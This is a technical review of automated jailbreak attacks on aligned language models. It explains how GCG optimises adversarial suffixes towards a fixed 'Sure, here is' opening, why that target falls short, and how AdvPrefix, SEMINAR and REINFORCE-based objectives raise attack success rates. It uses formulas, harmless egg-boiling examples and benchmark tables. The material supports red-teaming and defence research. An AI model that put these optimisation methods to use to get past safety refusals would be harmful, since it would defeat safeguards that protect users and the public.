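# Jailbreaks that target harmful meaning instead of a fixed opening phrase

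## How jailbreaks are optimised towards a fixed opening

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful request past an aligned language model, meaning one trained to be helpful but to refuse such requests. People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, often as role-play. Researchers have since automated the work, largely to find a model's weaknesses before malicious users do. An automated search needs a way to score prompts, and the usual score is the probability that the model begins its answer with a set phrase such as "Sure, here is". Several newer attacks instead target the meaning of the answer or the model's internal state, and the case for them rests on the problems with targeting a set phrase.

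### Tokens, refusals and access

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole phrase is therefore a product. For a prompt $x$ and a phrase with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_H$,

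$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

If "Sure" has a probability of 0.02 as the first word and the rest of the phrase has a probability of 0.5 after "Sure", the whole phrase has a probability of 0.01.

A model trained only on internet text will continue almost any text, including harmful requests. Developers then teach it to refuse by fine-tuning it on example answers written by people, and then adjusting it with rewards or preferences over candidate answers. In a chat product, the model's input contains the developer's standing instructions followed by the user's words, with markers showing whose turn it is. An attacker using the chat window controls only the user's part.

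An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output, while one with black-box access can only send text and read the reply. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) point out in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that anyone with the weights could fine-tune the refusals away without clever prompts. Prompt search on open models is a worry mainly because a prompt found on one model can be used against another whose weights are secret, which is called transfer.

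### The GCG objective

The reference point for this whole line of work is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG leaves the user's request $q$ as it is and adds an adversarial suffix $s$, a string of extra tokens meant to change how the model responds. The attacker chooses an opening $y^*$ and looks for the suffix that makes it most probable, which is the same as minimising the loss

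$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(y^* \mid q, s).$$

For a harmless request such as "Tell me how to boil an egg", $y^*$ would be "Sure, here is how to boil an egg". The loss does not depend on anything the model writes after this opening.

Zou and colleagues give two reasons for targeting an opening phrase rather than a complete answer. A complete answer prescribes one text when many others would do, some of which the model is more likely to produce. It also ties the suffix to one request, when the attacker would like a suffix that works for all of them. The target phrase repeats the request because, if it were only the word "Sure", a suffix telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke would score well without getting the request answered. The attacker hopes that once the suffix makes this opening the most likely response, the model will continue with the rest of the answer.

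There is good evidence, at least for models of the period, that the first few words of an answer strongly affect whether the rest is harmful. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two aligned models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. They then started the unaligned base models' answers with a refusal phrase, which reproduced much of the effect of safety training. The share of harmful answers from the Llama base model fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. When they instead gave the aligned models the first tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens.

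They attribute this shallowness to how refusal training works. People who write example answers hardly ever write one that starts to comply and then refuses. Reward-based training scores answers the model itself produces, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces an answer that starts to comply, so training doesn't correct what it does after such an opening. The aligned model's token probabilities differ from the base model's mostly at the very start of the answer. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still treats this shallowness as a known property of current models.

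Producing the opening does not fully explain why these jailbreaks work, though. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports that, of 1,200 GCG suffixes made on the small model Gemma2-2B, most led to higher success than random suffixes even when the opening had already been supplied. If a suffix worked only by producing the opening, it should have had no effect in that test. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) also call the objective misspecified, because models often produce the opening and then fail to give a full answer.

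### Swapping tokens

Ordinary gradient descent can't find the suffix because it makes small, continuous adjustments, and tokens are discrete. GCG instead uses the gradient to shortlist, for each position in the suffix, the replacement tokens it estimates would lower the loss most. It then draws a random batch of single-token swaps from those shortlists, runs the model to get the true loss of each, keeps the best swap and repeats the process from the new suffix.

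An older method, AutoPrompt, works almost the same way as GCG but picks one position before trying replacements. Allowing replacements at every position made a surprisingly large difference. When the goal was to make Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, output an exact harmful string, Zou and colleagues report 25% success for AutoPrompt and 88% for GCG. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, they report 3% and 57%. To find one suffix that worked for many requests, they summed the losses over the requests, and also over several models when they wanted the suffix to transfer to other models.

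Jain and colleagues estimate that GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than comparable attacks on image models. GCG dates from 2023, but newer work still builds on it. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, September 2026) uses it as a baseline and keeps its loss, which measures how improbable an affirmative opening is.

### Judges, success rates and benchmarks

A low loss is not yet a jailbreak. Something has to decide whether the answer fulfils the harmful request, and that something is the judge: a classifier or another language model. The attack success rate is the share of test requests for which the judge scores the attack as successful. With $a_i$ for the model's answer to test prompt $i$, $b_i$ for the behaviour requested, and $c$ equal to 1 if the judge accepts the answer and 0 if not,

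$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(a_i, b_i).$$

The number depends heavily on $c$. A common early shortcut was to count every answer without a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry" as a success. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG's success rate on the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B was 93.3% when scored by refusal words and 62.6% when GPT-4o judged the content.

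AdvBench, a collection of test requests that Zou and colleagues built alongside GCG, recurs throughout this literature. It contains 500 harmful strings, which the attacker must make the model reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions, for which any reasonable attempt to comply counts. The behaviours are rather repetitive. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, note that 25 of them contain the word "bomb", and used a more varied subset of 50.

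Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) released *HarmBench* in February 2024, about seven months after AdvBench, having found at least nine incompatible evaluation set-ups in earlier papers. Its 510 behaviours include 200 plain requests in the style of AdvBench, 100 requests for copyrighted text, 100 requests that refer to an accompanying passage, and 110 that come with an image. The subjects range from cybercrime and chemical or biological weapons to harassment and misinformation. For everything except copyright, the judge is a version of Llama 2 13B fine-tuned for the purpose. It counts an answer as a success if the model clearly attempted what the request asked, even if, say, the code it wrote doesn't run. This makes sense for testing refusals, because it separates whether a model complies from how well it can do the task, but it also means that a successful answer need not be useful. Mazeika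 and colleagues also fixed the length of the answers under test, since length alone could change the success rate by up to 30% under word matching.

### Three complaints

Critics of optimising towards a fixed opening say that the search stalls, and that the resulting prompts read as gibberish and transfer poorly to other models. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) makes all three criticisms. These problems are real, but it is less clear how much of each comes from the fixed opening and how much from the way GCG searches.

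GCG can stall because it always continues from the current best suffix. Tan and colleagues describe it getting stuck in local minima, where no single token swap helps although a much better suffix exists elsewhere. In their tests, its success rate fell from 62.6% on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to 39.9% on a 1-billion-parameter Llama and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B. They attribute the drop to the more complicated loss surfaces of larger models. But the three models come from different families, so differences in training could explain the drop just as well. Mazeika and colleagues, who compared sizes within families, found no link between size and robustness.

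*Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the fixed opening is itself a problem, because the loss may still penalise a model that is ready to answer in its own style, even for differences in the formatting of the last tokens. Its alternative scores only the first few tokens of the target and changes the prompt to spell out the form the answer should take. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the two changes together raised the success rate from 31.5% to 85.2%. The looser scoring alone gave 25.8%, no better than the baseline, and the changed prompt alone gave 51.0%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the looser scoring alone cut the success rate from 50.8% to 20.7%, while the changed prompt alone raised it to 81.7%, slightly above the two together. The results varied a lot between runs, but they suggest that telling the model how to begin helped more than scoring its opening less strictly.

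A better search can also make attacks much more successful without changing the target. Xiao and colleagues kept the affirmative opening but replaced one long greedy run with many short ones, continuing only the promising suffixes. This raised GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 43.7% to 78.7%. A stalled search is therefore not enough to show that the target is bad.

The gibberish complaint needs a measure of how natural a text is, and the standard one is perplexity. It expresses how unexpected a text is to a language model. If the model gives a whole text $x$ of $N$ tokens the probability $p(x)$, the perplexity is

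$$\text{PPL}(x) = p(x)^{-1/N}.$$

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short phrase the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. The model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Four tokens that hardly belong together might have probabilities of 0.01, 0.001, 0.02 and 0.005. Their product is one in a billion, so the perplexity is about 178.

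GCG suffixes are unreadable because nothing in the loss rewards readable text, and this makes them easy to detect. Jain and colleagues set a filter to reject any prompt with a higher perplexity than the highest in AdvBench. On each of five models, at most 1% of GCG prompts got past it. The filter also rejected up to about one in ten ordinary requests, which is too many for a product that discards whatever it flags. They then added a perplexity term to the attack's loss. As the weight on that term grew, the attack soon did worse than no suffix at all, because the optimiser could not find text that was both fluent and effective.

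Gibberish makes an attack easier for defenders to detect, and attacks that write fluent prompts remove that advantage. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on 3,000 records of fluent jailbreak attempts. The filter flagged none of them at any of five thresholds, and 346 successful jailbreaks passed through.

Early results suggested that optimised suffixes could transfer between models. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on open models and tested them on commercial ones. A suffix optimised only on Vicuna models worked for 34.3% of requests on GPT-3.5 and 34.5% on GPT-4. When a request counted as broken if any of several suffixes worked, the rates reached 86.6% and 46.9%, but only 2.1% on Claude 2. Meade and colleagues reproduced the GPT-3.5 result but found no consistent transfer across 13 open models. Suffixes optimised on Llama2-7B-Chat failed on Llama2-13B-Chat,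 and vice versa. The most resistant models had gone through reward-based preference training, while those with only supervised fine-tuning were easily jailbroken.

A suffix fitted to one model's exact wording could well be useless on a model that words things differently. Average transfer from Llama-3 rose from 18.4% to 50.3% when Yang and colleagues changed the prompt and loosened the scoring. But the changed prompt alone gave 44.8%, and the looser scoring alone gave 14.1%. Xiao and colleagues kept the fixed opening and raised GCG's average transfer from 52.5% to 69.7% by searching more broadly. The two groups tested different sets of target models, so their gains can't be compared directly.

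### One opening against many answers

The remaining argument against the fixed opening is about probability, and it is sound. Suppose developers have trained a model to refuse cooking questions, and an attacker is comparing two suffixes to add to a question about how to boil an egg. The probabilities below are invented, and we assume that every opening except the refusal leads to proper instructions.

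| Start of the answer | With suffix A | With suffix B |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure, here is how to boil an egg" | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| "Here is how to boil an egg" | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| "To boil an egg, start by" | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| "Boiling an egg takes" | 0.12 | 0.005 |
| "Place the egg in" | 0.08 | 0.005 |
| All helpful starts together | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| Refusal | 0.39 | 0.90 |

The fixed-opening loss uses only the first row. It is $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$ for suffix A and $-\ln 0.04 \approx 3.2$ for suffix B, so the search keeps B. But the model explains how to boil the egg 61 times in 100 with A and only 10 times in 100 with B. Computing the loss from the total instead reverses the order, giving $-\ln 0.61 \approx 0.5$ for A and $-\ln 0.10 \approx 2.3$ for B.

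Real models do have such habits. Zhu and colleagues observe that Llama-3 usually starts with "Here" and rarely with "Sure", and a target of "Here is" gave them lower losses and more successes. They also write down what an attacker would ideally minimise. With $\mathcal{Y}_x$ for the set of all answers that a judge accepts for request $x$, and $\theta$ for the attack prompt,

$$-\log \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}_x} p(y \mid \theta).$$

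The set contains too many answers for anyone to compute this sum. Methods that target meaning must therefore replace the sum with something they can compute, and they differ in which substitute they use.

### Two senses of "targeting meaning"

Published descriptions often use words like "semantic" and "representation" without distinguishing between two kinds of target. A meaning target is the set of output texts that have the wanted meaning, whatever their wording. The attack rewards any answer in that set, and a judge decides which answers belong to it. An activation target is a pattern in the model's activations, the numbers its inner layers compute as it processes a prompt. The attack tries to push those numbers towards the values they take when the model is about to answer, or away from those that go with refusal.

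AdvPrefix partly belongs with the methods that target meaning. It still targets exact openings, but chooses them by whether a judge accepts the answers that follow, and it can target several at once. The REINFORCE objective, named after a reinforcement learning method, is the clearest example of targeting meaning: it samples answers from the model and rewards those the judge labels harmful. Despite its name, the Semantic Representation Attack does not work on activations. *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2025) defines a semantic representation as an abstract meaning that many different texts can express, and defines the attack's objective over the set of answers that share that meaning.

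Some attacks target the refusal direction, a direction in activation space along which refused and answered requests differ. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) describes a recent, related suffix attack that uses activations to guide its search, where GCG uses the probability of an opening. Such a search needs white-box access to the model it runs on, whereas a judge can score text from any model. The search can also change the activations as intended but produce a useless answer, so the final count of successes still depends on a judge.

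## AdvPrefix: choosing openings that lead to full answers

AdvPrefix keeps an existing attack's search method and changes only the target phrase, which makes it a good test of how much that phrase matters. Zhu and colleagues developed it after concluding that "Sure, here is" is a poor target. The phrase is misspecified, because a model can begin with these words and still not fulfil the request. It is also overconstrained, because a model that is ready to answer may rarely phrase its answer that way.

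### What the usual objective leaves out

The ideal objective for an attack prompt $\theta$ is to minimise $-\log \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}_x} p(y \mid \theta)$, where $\mathcal{Y}_x$ is the set of all answers that fulfil request $x$. GCG and its relatives instead minimise $-\log p(y_p \mid \theta)$ for a single opening $y_p$. The probability of an opening is the total probability of all the answers that start with it,

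$$p(y_p \mid \theta) = \sum_{y_c} p(y_p \oplus y_c \mid \theta),$$

where $y_c$ is any continuation and $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. Some of these answers belong to $\mathcal{Y}_x$, but the sum also includes answers that trail off, change the subject or take back the promise of the first line. It leaves out good answers that start differently. The chance of success therefore has two parts:

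$$P(\text{success} \mid \theta) = p(y_p \mid \theta)\, P(\text{success} \mid y_p, \theta) + P(\text{success without } y_p \mid \theta).$$

The usual loss depends only on the probability of the target opening, $p(y_p \mid \theta)$. If the target is misspecified, $P(\text{success} \mid y_p, \theta)$ is low, so making the opening more likely does little to raise the chance of success. If the target is overconstrained, $p(y_p \mid \theta)$ is hard to raise, and making successful responses with other openings more likely doesn't reduce the loss.

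In this example with invented numbers, the model is again trained to refuse cooking questions. One suffix makes it start with "Sure, here is how to boil an egg" 95% of the time, but only 10% of those answers give instructions. Another suffix produces a different opening 60% of the time, and 80% of those answers give instructions. If the model gives instructions only after these openings, the first suffix succeeds 9.5% of the time and the second 48%. Yet the first has the lower loss on its own target opening, 0.05 compared with 0.51 for the second.

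### How attacks fail with the usual opening

To see how often this happens, Zhu and colleagues ran 800 GCG attacks on four open models, using 50 requests from AdvBench, and labelled the answers by hand. An answer counted as a success only if it was complete, on topic, detailed and realistic. They sorted the failures into direct refusals, incomplete answers and unfaithful answers. An incomplete answer to the egg question would stop after "Sure, here is how to boil an egg", or follow it with a disclaimer and a refusal. An unfaithful one might explain how to boil an egg in a video game.

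The table shows the results of using GCG to optimise a short suffix towards the usual opening. An automated judge that Zhu and colleagues built to apply the same standard scored the results.

| Model | Success | Direct refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 13.0% | 72.3% | 0.0% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.8% | 45.6% | 22.1% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16.8% | 48.3% | 16.8% | 18.1% |
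| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 11.2% | 4.0% | 17.0% | 67.8% |

The four models have similar success rates but fail in different ways. Llama-2, the oldest, mostly refused outright. Gemma-2 rarely refused and usually gave an off-topic or unrealistic answer instead. Zhu and colleagues suspect that developers trained newer models on the well-known attack phrases, so that the models avoid these openings or correct themselves afterwards. That would explain the pattern, but the researchers could not observe the training.

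Attacks that reached a lower loss met fewer direct refusals but more incomplete and unfaithful answers, and the failure rate stayed above 80%. Zhu and colleagues then replaced the search with prefilling, in which they wrote the opening into the model's answer themselves and let it continue. This is equivalent to a loss of zero. Direct refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than GCG's. This is strong evidence of misspecification, because no search could have reached a lower loss.

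*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* found that GCG suffixes provide extra help even after the opening is in place. Prefilling leaves out this help, but the usual loss doesn't optimize for it, so any such benefit is incidental.

The direct evidence that the phrase is overconstrained is weaker. Dropping "Sure" from the target on Llama-3 made the search easier, but success rates stayed the same or rose only slightly, so a more natural first word did little to improve the rest of the answer.

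### Choosing an opening

AdvPrefix scores candidate openings on two criteria, one for each fault. First, once the model has produced the opening, it should tend to continue with a full answer. If $r$ is 1 when a judge accepts the answer and 0 otherwise, the aim is to find an opening with a high value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_c \sim p(\cdot \mid \theta, y_p)}\left[r(x, y_p \oplus y_c)\right],$$

which is the share of continuations that succeed. Second, the opening should be fairly likely before any optimisation, so $-\log p(y_p \mid \theta_0)$ should be low for the starting prompt $\theta_0$.

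The first quantity depends on the final attack prompt, but the attacker has to choose an opening before that prompt exists. Zhu and colleagues therefore estimate it by prefilling. They use a simple handwritten prompt, start the answer with the candidate opening, let the model finish it several times and count how often the judge accepts the result. Across the four models and 50 requests, this estimate correlated with how often the eventual attack succeeded.

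The candidate openings come from "uncensored" models, which other developers have altered so that they rarely refuse. The model under attack influences the wording as it is generated, so the openings sound more like its own answers. The two criteria, how reliably an opening leads to a full answer and how likely the model is to produce it, often conflict. "Here is how to boil an egg. First, fill a pan with water" almost commits the model to giving instructions, but it is far less likely to appear than "Here is". AdvPrefix combines the two scores and chooses once for each model and request.

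It can also aim for several openings at once. With $\mathcal{Y}_p$ for the chosen set, the loss is

$$-\log \sum_{y_p \in \mathcal{Y}_p} p(y_p \mid \theta).$$

This loss has the same form as the ideal objective, but it sums over a handful of openings instead of all acceptable answers. Because the sum is inside the logarithm, one likely opening is enough to make the loss low. If two openings have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.001, the loss is 0.51. Adding up a separate loss for each would give 7.4, which would push the search to make the unlikely opening common too. No opening in the set may be the beginning of another, because the sum would then count some answers twice.

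Zhu and colleagues kept a text target because scoring it takes little compute. To estimate how often a prompt leads to a full answer, an attacker would have to sample many answers for every prompt it tries, and a judge may need to read hundreds of tokens of each. Computing the probability of a known phrase requires no sampling. AdvPrefix does its sampling and judging before the search starts, whereas the REINFORCE objective requires both during the search.

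### Success before and after

The next table gives GCG's success rates with the usual opening and with AdvPrefix. The long suffix has twice as many tokens as the short one. In the whole-prompt tests, GCG generated the entire prompt, which was the same length as the long suffix and did not include the original request.

| Model | Attack | Usual opening | One chosen opening | Several chosen openings |
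|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Short suffix | 13.0% | 24.0% | 26.0% |
| | Longer suffix | 26.1% | 38.6% | 37.5% |
| | Whole prompt | 42.1% | 72.6% | not tested |
| Llama-3 | Short suffix | 12.8% | 54.6% | 54.0% |
| | Longer suffix | 16.4% | 69.7% | 70.0% |
| | Whole prompt | 14.1% | 79.5% | not tested |
| Llama-3.1 | Short suffix | 16.8% | 45.0% | 60.0% |
| | Longer suffix | 16.5% | 53.5% | 61.0% |
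| | Whole prompt | 47.0% | 58.9% | not tested |
| Gemma-2 | Short suffix | 11.2% | 42.0% | 40.0% |
| | Longer suffix | 9.5% | 51.0% | 53.3% |
| | Whole prompt | 7.4% | 51.2% | not tested |

AdvPrefix did better in every row of the table, but the gains vary widely. In the NeurIPS 2025 version of the paper, Zhu and colleagues lead with the largest gain, a rise from 14% to 80% on Llama-3 in the whole-prompt test. On Llama-3.1, the gain on the same test was only 12 points.

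The scores come from a prompted version of Llama-3.1-70B, which matched the human labels 91.8% of the time, compared with 85.5% to 89.3% for three existing judges. The evaluation is somewhat circular because the same judge helped choose the openings. But scores from the other judges also rose on every model in the whole-prompt tests, by 44 to 70 points on Llama-3 and by 6 to 21 points on Llama-3.1.

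Using a short suffix and several chosen openings reduced incomplete answers from 22.1% to 1.0% on Llama-3 and from 17.0% to 2.0% on Gemma-2. Unfaithful answers fell from 67.8% to 42.0% on Gemma-2 but barely changed on Llama-3. They rose from 18.1% to 28.0% on Llama-3.1, where many attempts that had ended in refusal now ended in an unfaithful answer.

The chosen openings also helped a second attack, AutoDAN, which writes more fluent prompts. Its success rate rose from 5.2% to 77.9% on Llama-3 and by 9 to 16 points on the other three models. Zhu and colleagues also had a judge compare the answers GCG produced with those of an uncensored model. GCG's were more harmful about 10% of the time with the usual opening and 30% to 50% of the time with AdvPrefix. None of the answers contained materially harmful information that wasn't already available online.

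### A bad phrase, or any phrase at all?

AdvPrefix falls between targeting a fixed phrase and targeting meaning. It closes only part of the gap, so there is still reason to give up text targets.

On Llama-3, the choice of phrase accounted for most of the failure in the whole-prompt test. A better phrase added 65 points, leaving only about 20 points of failure for all other causes, including the use of a phrase at all. On Llama-2, much of the failure had other causes. With the longer suffix and a well-chosen opening, 53.5% of attempts still ended in a direct refusal. When GCG could write the whole prompt, that fell to 2.6%, and success rose from 38.6% to 72.6%. Having to leave the original request in the prompt therefore seems to have been a large part of the obstacle. Gemma-2 provides the strongest evidence that text targets themselves are a problem, because even in the whole-prompt test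 36.9% of its answers were unfaithful.

Using several openings should help if relying on one phrase is a serious handicap. It helped on Llama-3.1, by 15 points with the short suffix and 7.5 with the longer one. On the other three models, the difference was at most 2.3 points in either direction. This is a weak test, because a few openings chosen in the same way still cover only a small fraction of the acceptable answers.

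Tests by another group support the main result but suggest that a better opening phrase helps only when the search is reasonably long. *NonTextual Target Attack* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared AdvPrefix with GCG on five open models, using HarmBench's judge to measure success. When both methods were limited to a small search budget, AdvPrefix had no advantage, with an average success rate of 17.6% against GCG's 20.0%. At each method's default settings, AdvPrefix averaged 77.4% and GCG 36.8%.

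Huang and colleagues' own attack, which has no preset phrase, averaged 96.4%. It uses a safety classifier to guide changes to a numerical representation of the model's current answer until the classifier rates it unsafe, then adjusts the suffix to move the model's output in that direction. Huang and colleagues argue that AdvPrefix "still relies on a targeted objective" and so keeps part of the old limitation. The 19-point gap fits that argument but doesn't prove it, because their attack also replaces GCG's token swaps with a different kind of search.

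Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, avoided this problem by keeping the search the same and changing only the score. They attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat with 100 requests, rewording each request step by step. According to HarmBench's judge, 8% succeeded when the search favoured prompts that made "Sure, here is" likely, and 59% succeeded when a small model scored the harmfulness of the whole answer instead. But they used the bare "Sure, here is", without the restated request that GCG's target includes to keep the answer on topic, and did not try an AdvPrefix opening in the same search. The 51-point difference therefore combines the effect of using a poor phrase with the effect of using any phrase at all.

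The problem may instead be fixing the phrase too early. AdvPrefix judges its openings before the search begins, but every change to the suffix also changes which answers the model is likely to give. Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* and choose a new target in each round from answers the model has just produced. They report 100% success on four models where the strongest earlier attacks averaged 53.2%. The gain can't all be credited to the changing target, because their scoring of success closely resembles their scoring of targets, and the attack also adjusts the suffix length and search effort. Within each round, the attack still aims at one exact text, but this seems to be much less of a handicap when the model is already likely to write that text.

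### Rewarding similar wording

Yang, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *SEMINAR*, also blame fixed targets for suffixes that generalise poorly and attacks that end in stock refusals. Their loss rewards answers close in meaning to the target, so an affirmative answer in different words also scores well. They report that SEMINAR outperformed the baseline attacks, produced more varied affirmative answers and transferred strongly between models.

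SEMINAR also gives more weight to the first few tokens, an idea that *Don't Say No* (2024) introduced. The usual loss weights every token equally, although the first few largely decide whether the model complies. Suppose the first token of a ten-token target has a probability of 0.01 and the other nine have 0.99. The average loss is 0.47. If all ten tokens have a probability of 0.6, the average loss is slightly worse, at 0.51, but the model produces the intended first token 60% of the time instead of 1%.

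The similarity loss loosens the target, while the weighting makes its beginning count for more. *Guiding not Forcing* found that looser scoring alone did not help on the attacked model, so the weighting may account for a good share of SEMINAR's results. Similarity also addresses only one of the two faults that Zhu and colleagues identified. "Of course, these are the steps for boiling an egg" means much the same as the usual opening, and a model can stop after it just as easily.

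## The REINFORCE objective: rewarding any harmful answer

A judge that reads the whole answer can correct both faults of the usual opening, because it gives full credit for harmful instructions however the answer starts and none for a promise without instructions. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) uses the judge's score as the search objective, looking for the prompt with the highest average score over the answers the model would give. Zhu and colleagues had kept a text target to avoid sampling and judging answers at every step, so the new objective needs to produce better results to justify the extra computation.

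### Maximising the expected score

Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model responds to the attack prompt $x$ with the answer $y$, and let $R(y)$ be the judge's score for that answer, from 0 to 1. The attacker maximises

$$J(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}[R(y)] = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, R(y).$$

If the judge scores every answer 0 or 1, $J(x)$ is the total probability of the answers it accepts. This is the same sum as in the ideal objective, which AdvPrefix approximates with a few openings. With scores in between, $J(x)$ is still the probability of a harmful answer as long as the judge is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that 70% of the answers it scores at 0.7 are harmful.

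GCG needs a gradient, and it is not obvious where one would come from. The model picks its words at random, and the judge is a separate model that reads the finished text. REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that Williams published in 1992, gets round this. The prompt affects the average only through the probabilities, so

$$\nabla J(x) = \sum_y R(y)\, \nabla p(y \mid x).$$

The derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$. Substituting this turns the sum back into an average over the model's own answers:

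$$\nabla J(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, R(y)\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(y)\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x)\right].$$

The attacker can estimate this average by sampling a few answers. The judge only has to give each one a numerical score. The remaining factor, $\nabla \log p(y \mid x)$, comes from the attacked model, and GCG already computes this gradient for its fixed opening.

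According to Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood*, the identity assumes that the probabilities change smoothly with the prompt, the set of possible answers stays the same, and the score does not depend directly on the suffix. Tokens are discrete, so the attack meets the smoothness condition only by treating the choice of token as continuous while it computes the gradient, as GCG does. It meets the last condition by showing the judge the original request without the suffix.

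An estimate from a few samples is noisy. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline from each score. A constant baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and so $\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log p] = \sum_y \nabla p = 0$. Geisler and colleagues use the average score of the other sampled answers. With $K$ answers, the weight of answer $i$ is

$$w_i = R(y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R(y_j),$$

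and the loss is $-\sum_i w_i \log p(y_i \mid x)$. Lowering this loss makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely.

### One update by hand

Suppose again that developers have trained a model to refuse cooking questions, and that it can give only three answers to a question about boiling an egg. The attacker samples each answer once, and the judge accepts only answers that give real instructions.

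| Answer | Probability before | Score | Weight | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with cooking" | 0.70 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.52 |
| "Sure, here is how to boil an egg", then nothing | 0.20 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.15 |
| "Place the egg in boiling water for eight minutes" | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

The answers other than the refusal score 0 and 1, which average 0.5. The refusal's weight is therefore $0 - 0.5 = -0.5$, and the empty promise gets the same weight. The instructions get $1 - 0 = 1$, because the other two answers both score 0.

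If the attacker could adjust the three answers' probabilities independently, a gradient step of size one would multiply each one by $e^{w_i}$ and rescale them to sum to 1. The products are 0.425, 0.121 and 0.272, and dividing each by their sum, 0.818, gives the last column. The expected score rises from 0.10 to 0.33. GCG's usual loss would have raised the probability of the second answer, which falls here. A real attacker can only change the prompt, which shifts all the probabilities together, so real steps won't follow this calculation nearly as closely.

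### When every answer is a refusal

The example included a success by luck. With these probabilities, three random samples contain no instructions 73% of the time. All three scores are then 0, so all three weights are 0 and there is nothing to guide the search. The problem is far worse on a well-aligned model, which might comply with a harmful request once in thousands of attempts.

Geisler and colleagues deal with this in several ways. They add a small constant to the baseline, as if there were one more answer with a score of 0.1:

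$$w_i = R(y_i) - \frac{1}{K}\Big(0.1 + \sum_{j \neq i} R(y_j)\Big).$$

Three refusals now get a weight of about −0.03 each, so the search moves away from them. This is weak guidance, because making one refusal less likely may just make a different one more likely.

They also add a ready-made "seed" answer to the sample and count its score as at least 0.5, even if the judge scores it lower. By default, the seed is the "Sure, here is" opening. With one seed and two refusals, the seed's weight is $0.5 - 0.1/3 \approx 0.47$ and each refusal's is $-(0.1 + 0.5)/3 = -0.2$. Early on, the attack therefore works much like GCG with an extra push away from refusals. Once the model produces a harmful answer, the attack stores it and includes it in later samples, so the search no longer depends on the seed.

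### Combining the objective with GCG and PGD

In each step of the GCG version, the model generates answers, the judge scores them, and the gradient of the weighted loss guides which token swaps become candidates. Generating new answers for every candidate would take too much compute, so the attack keeps the answers and weights fixed within the step and computes how likely each candidate makes those answers. If the only answer in the sample is the fixed opening, the method is the same as ordinary GCG.

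The second version uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which Geisler and colleagues adapted to language models in 2024. PGD represents each position in the prompt as a blend of tokens, such as 80% one token and 20% another. It adjusts all the blends at once by following the gradient, then projects them back to valid blends that lie close to a single token. Rounding each blend to one token gives a real prompt, which the model uses to generate the answers for the next step.

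The new loss's gradient mattered less than the derivation suggests. On Llama 3 8B, GCG did well when it used the old fixed-opening gradient to propose swaps and the new loss only to choose among them. Even random swaps beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin if the new loss was used to select the best one. Geisler and colleagues suspect that this is because GCG tries so many varied candidates in each step. The GCG version therefore seems to improve mostly because it ranks prompts better.

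### Adaptive, distributional and semantic

Geisler and colleagues call their objective adaptive because the target follows the model's own answers. In one run on Llama 3, a random answer was harmful at step 7, and the attack stored it. By step 17, the model's greedy answer, which it forms by always picking the most likely next token, was harmful too. The seed opening grew slightly more likely at first, then less likely as the search moved towards answers the model was more likely to give.

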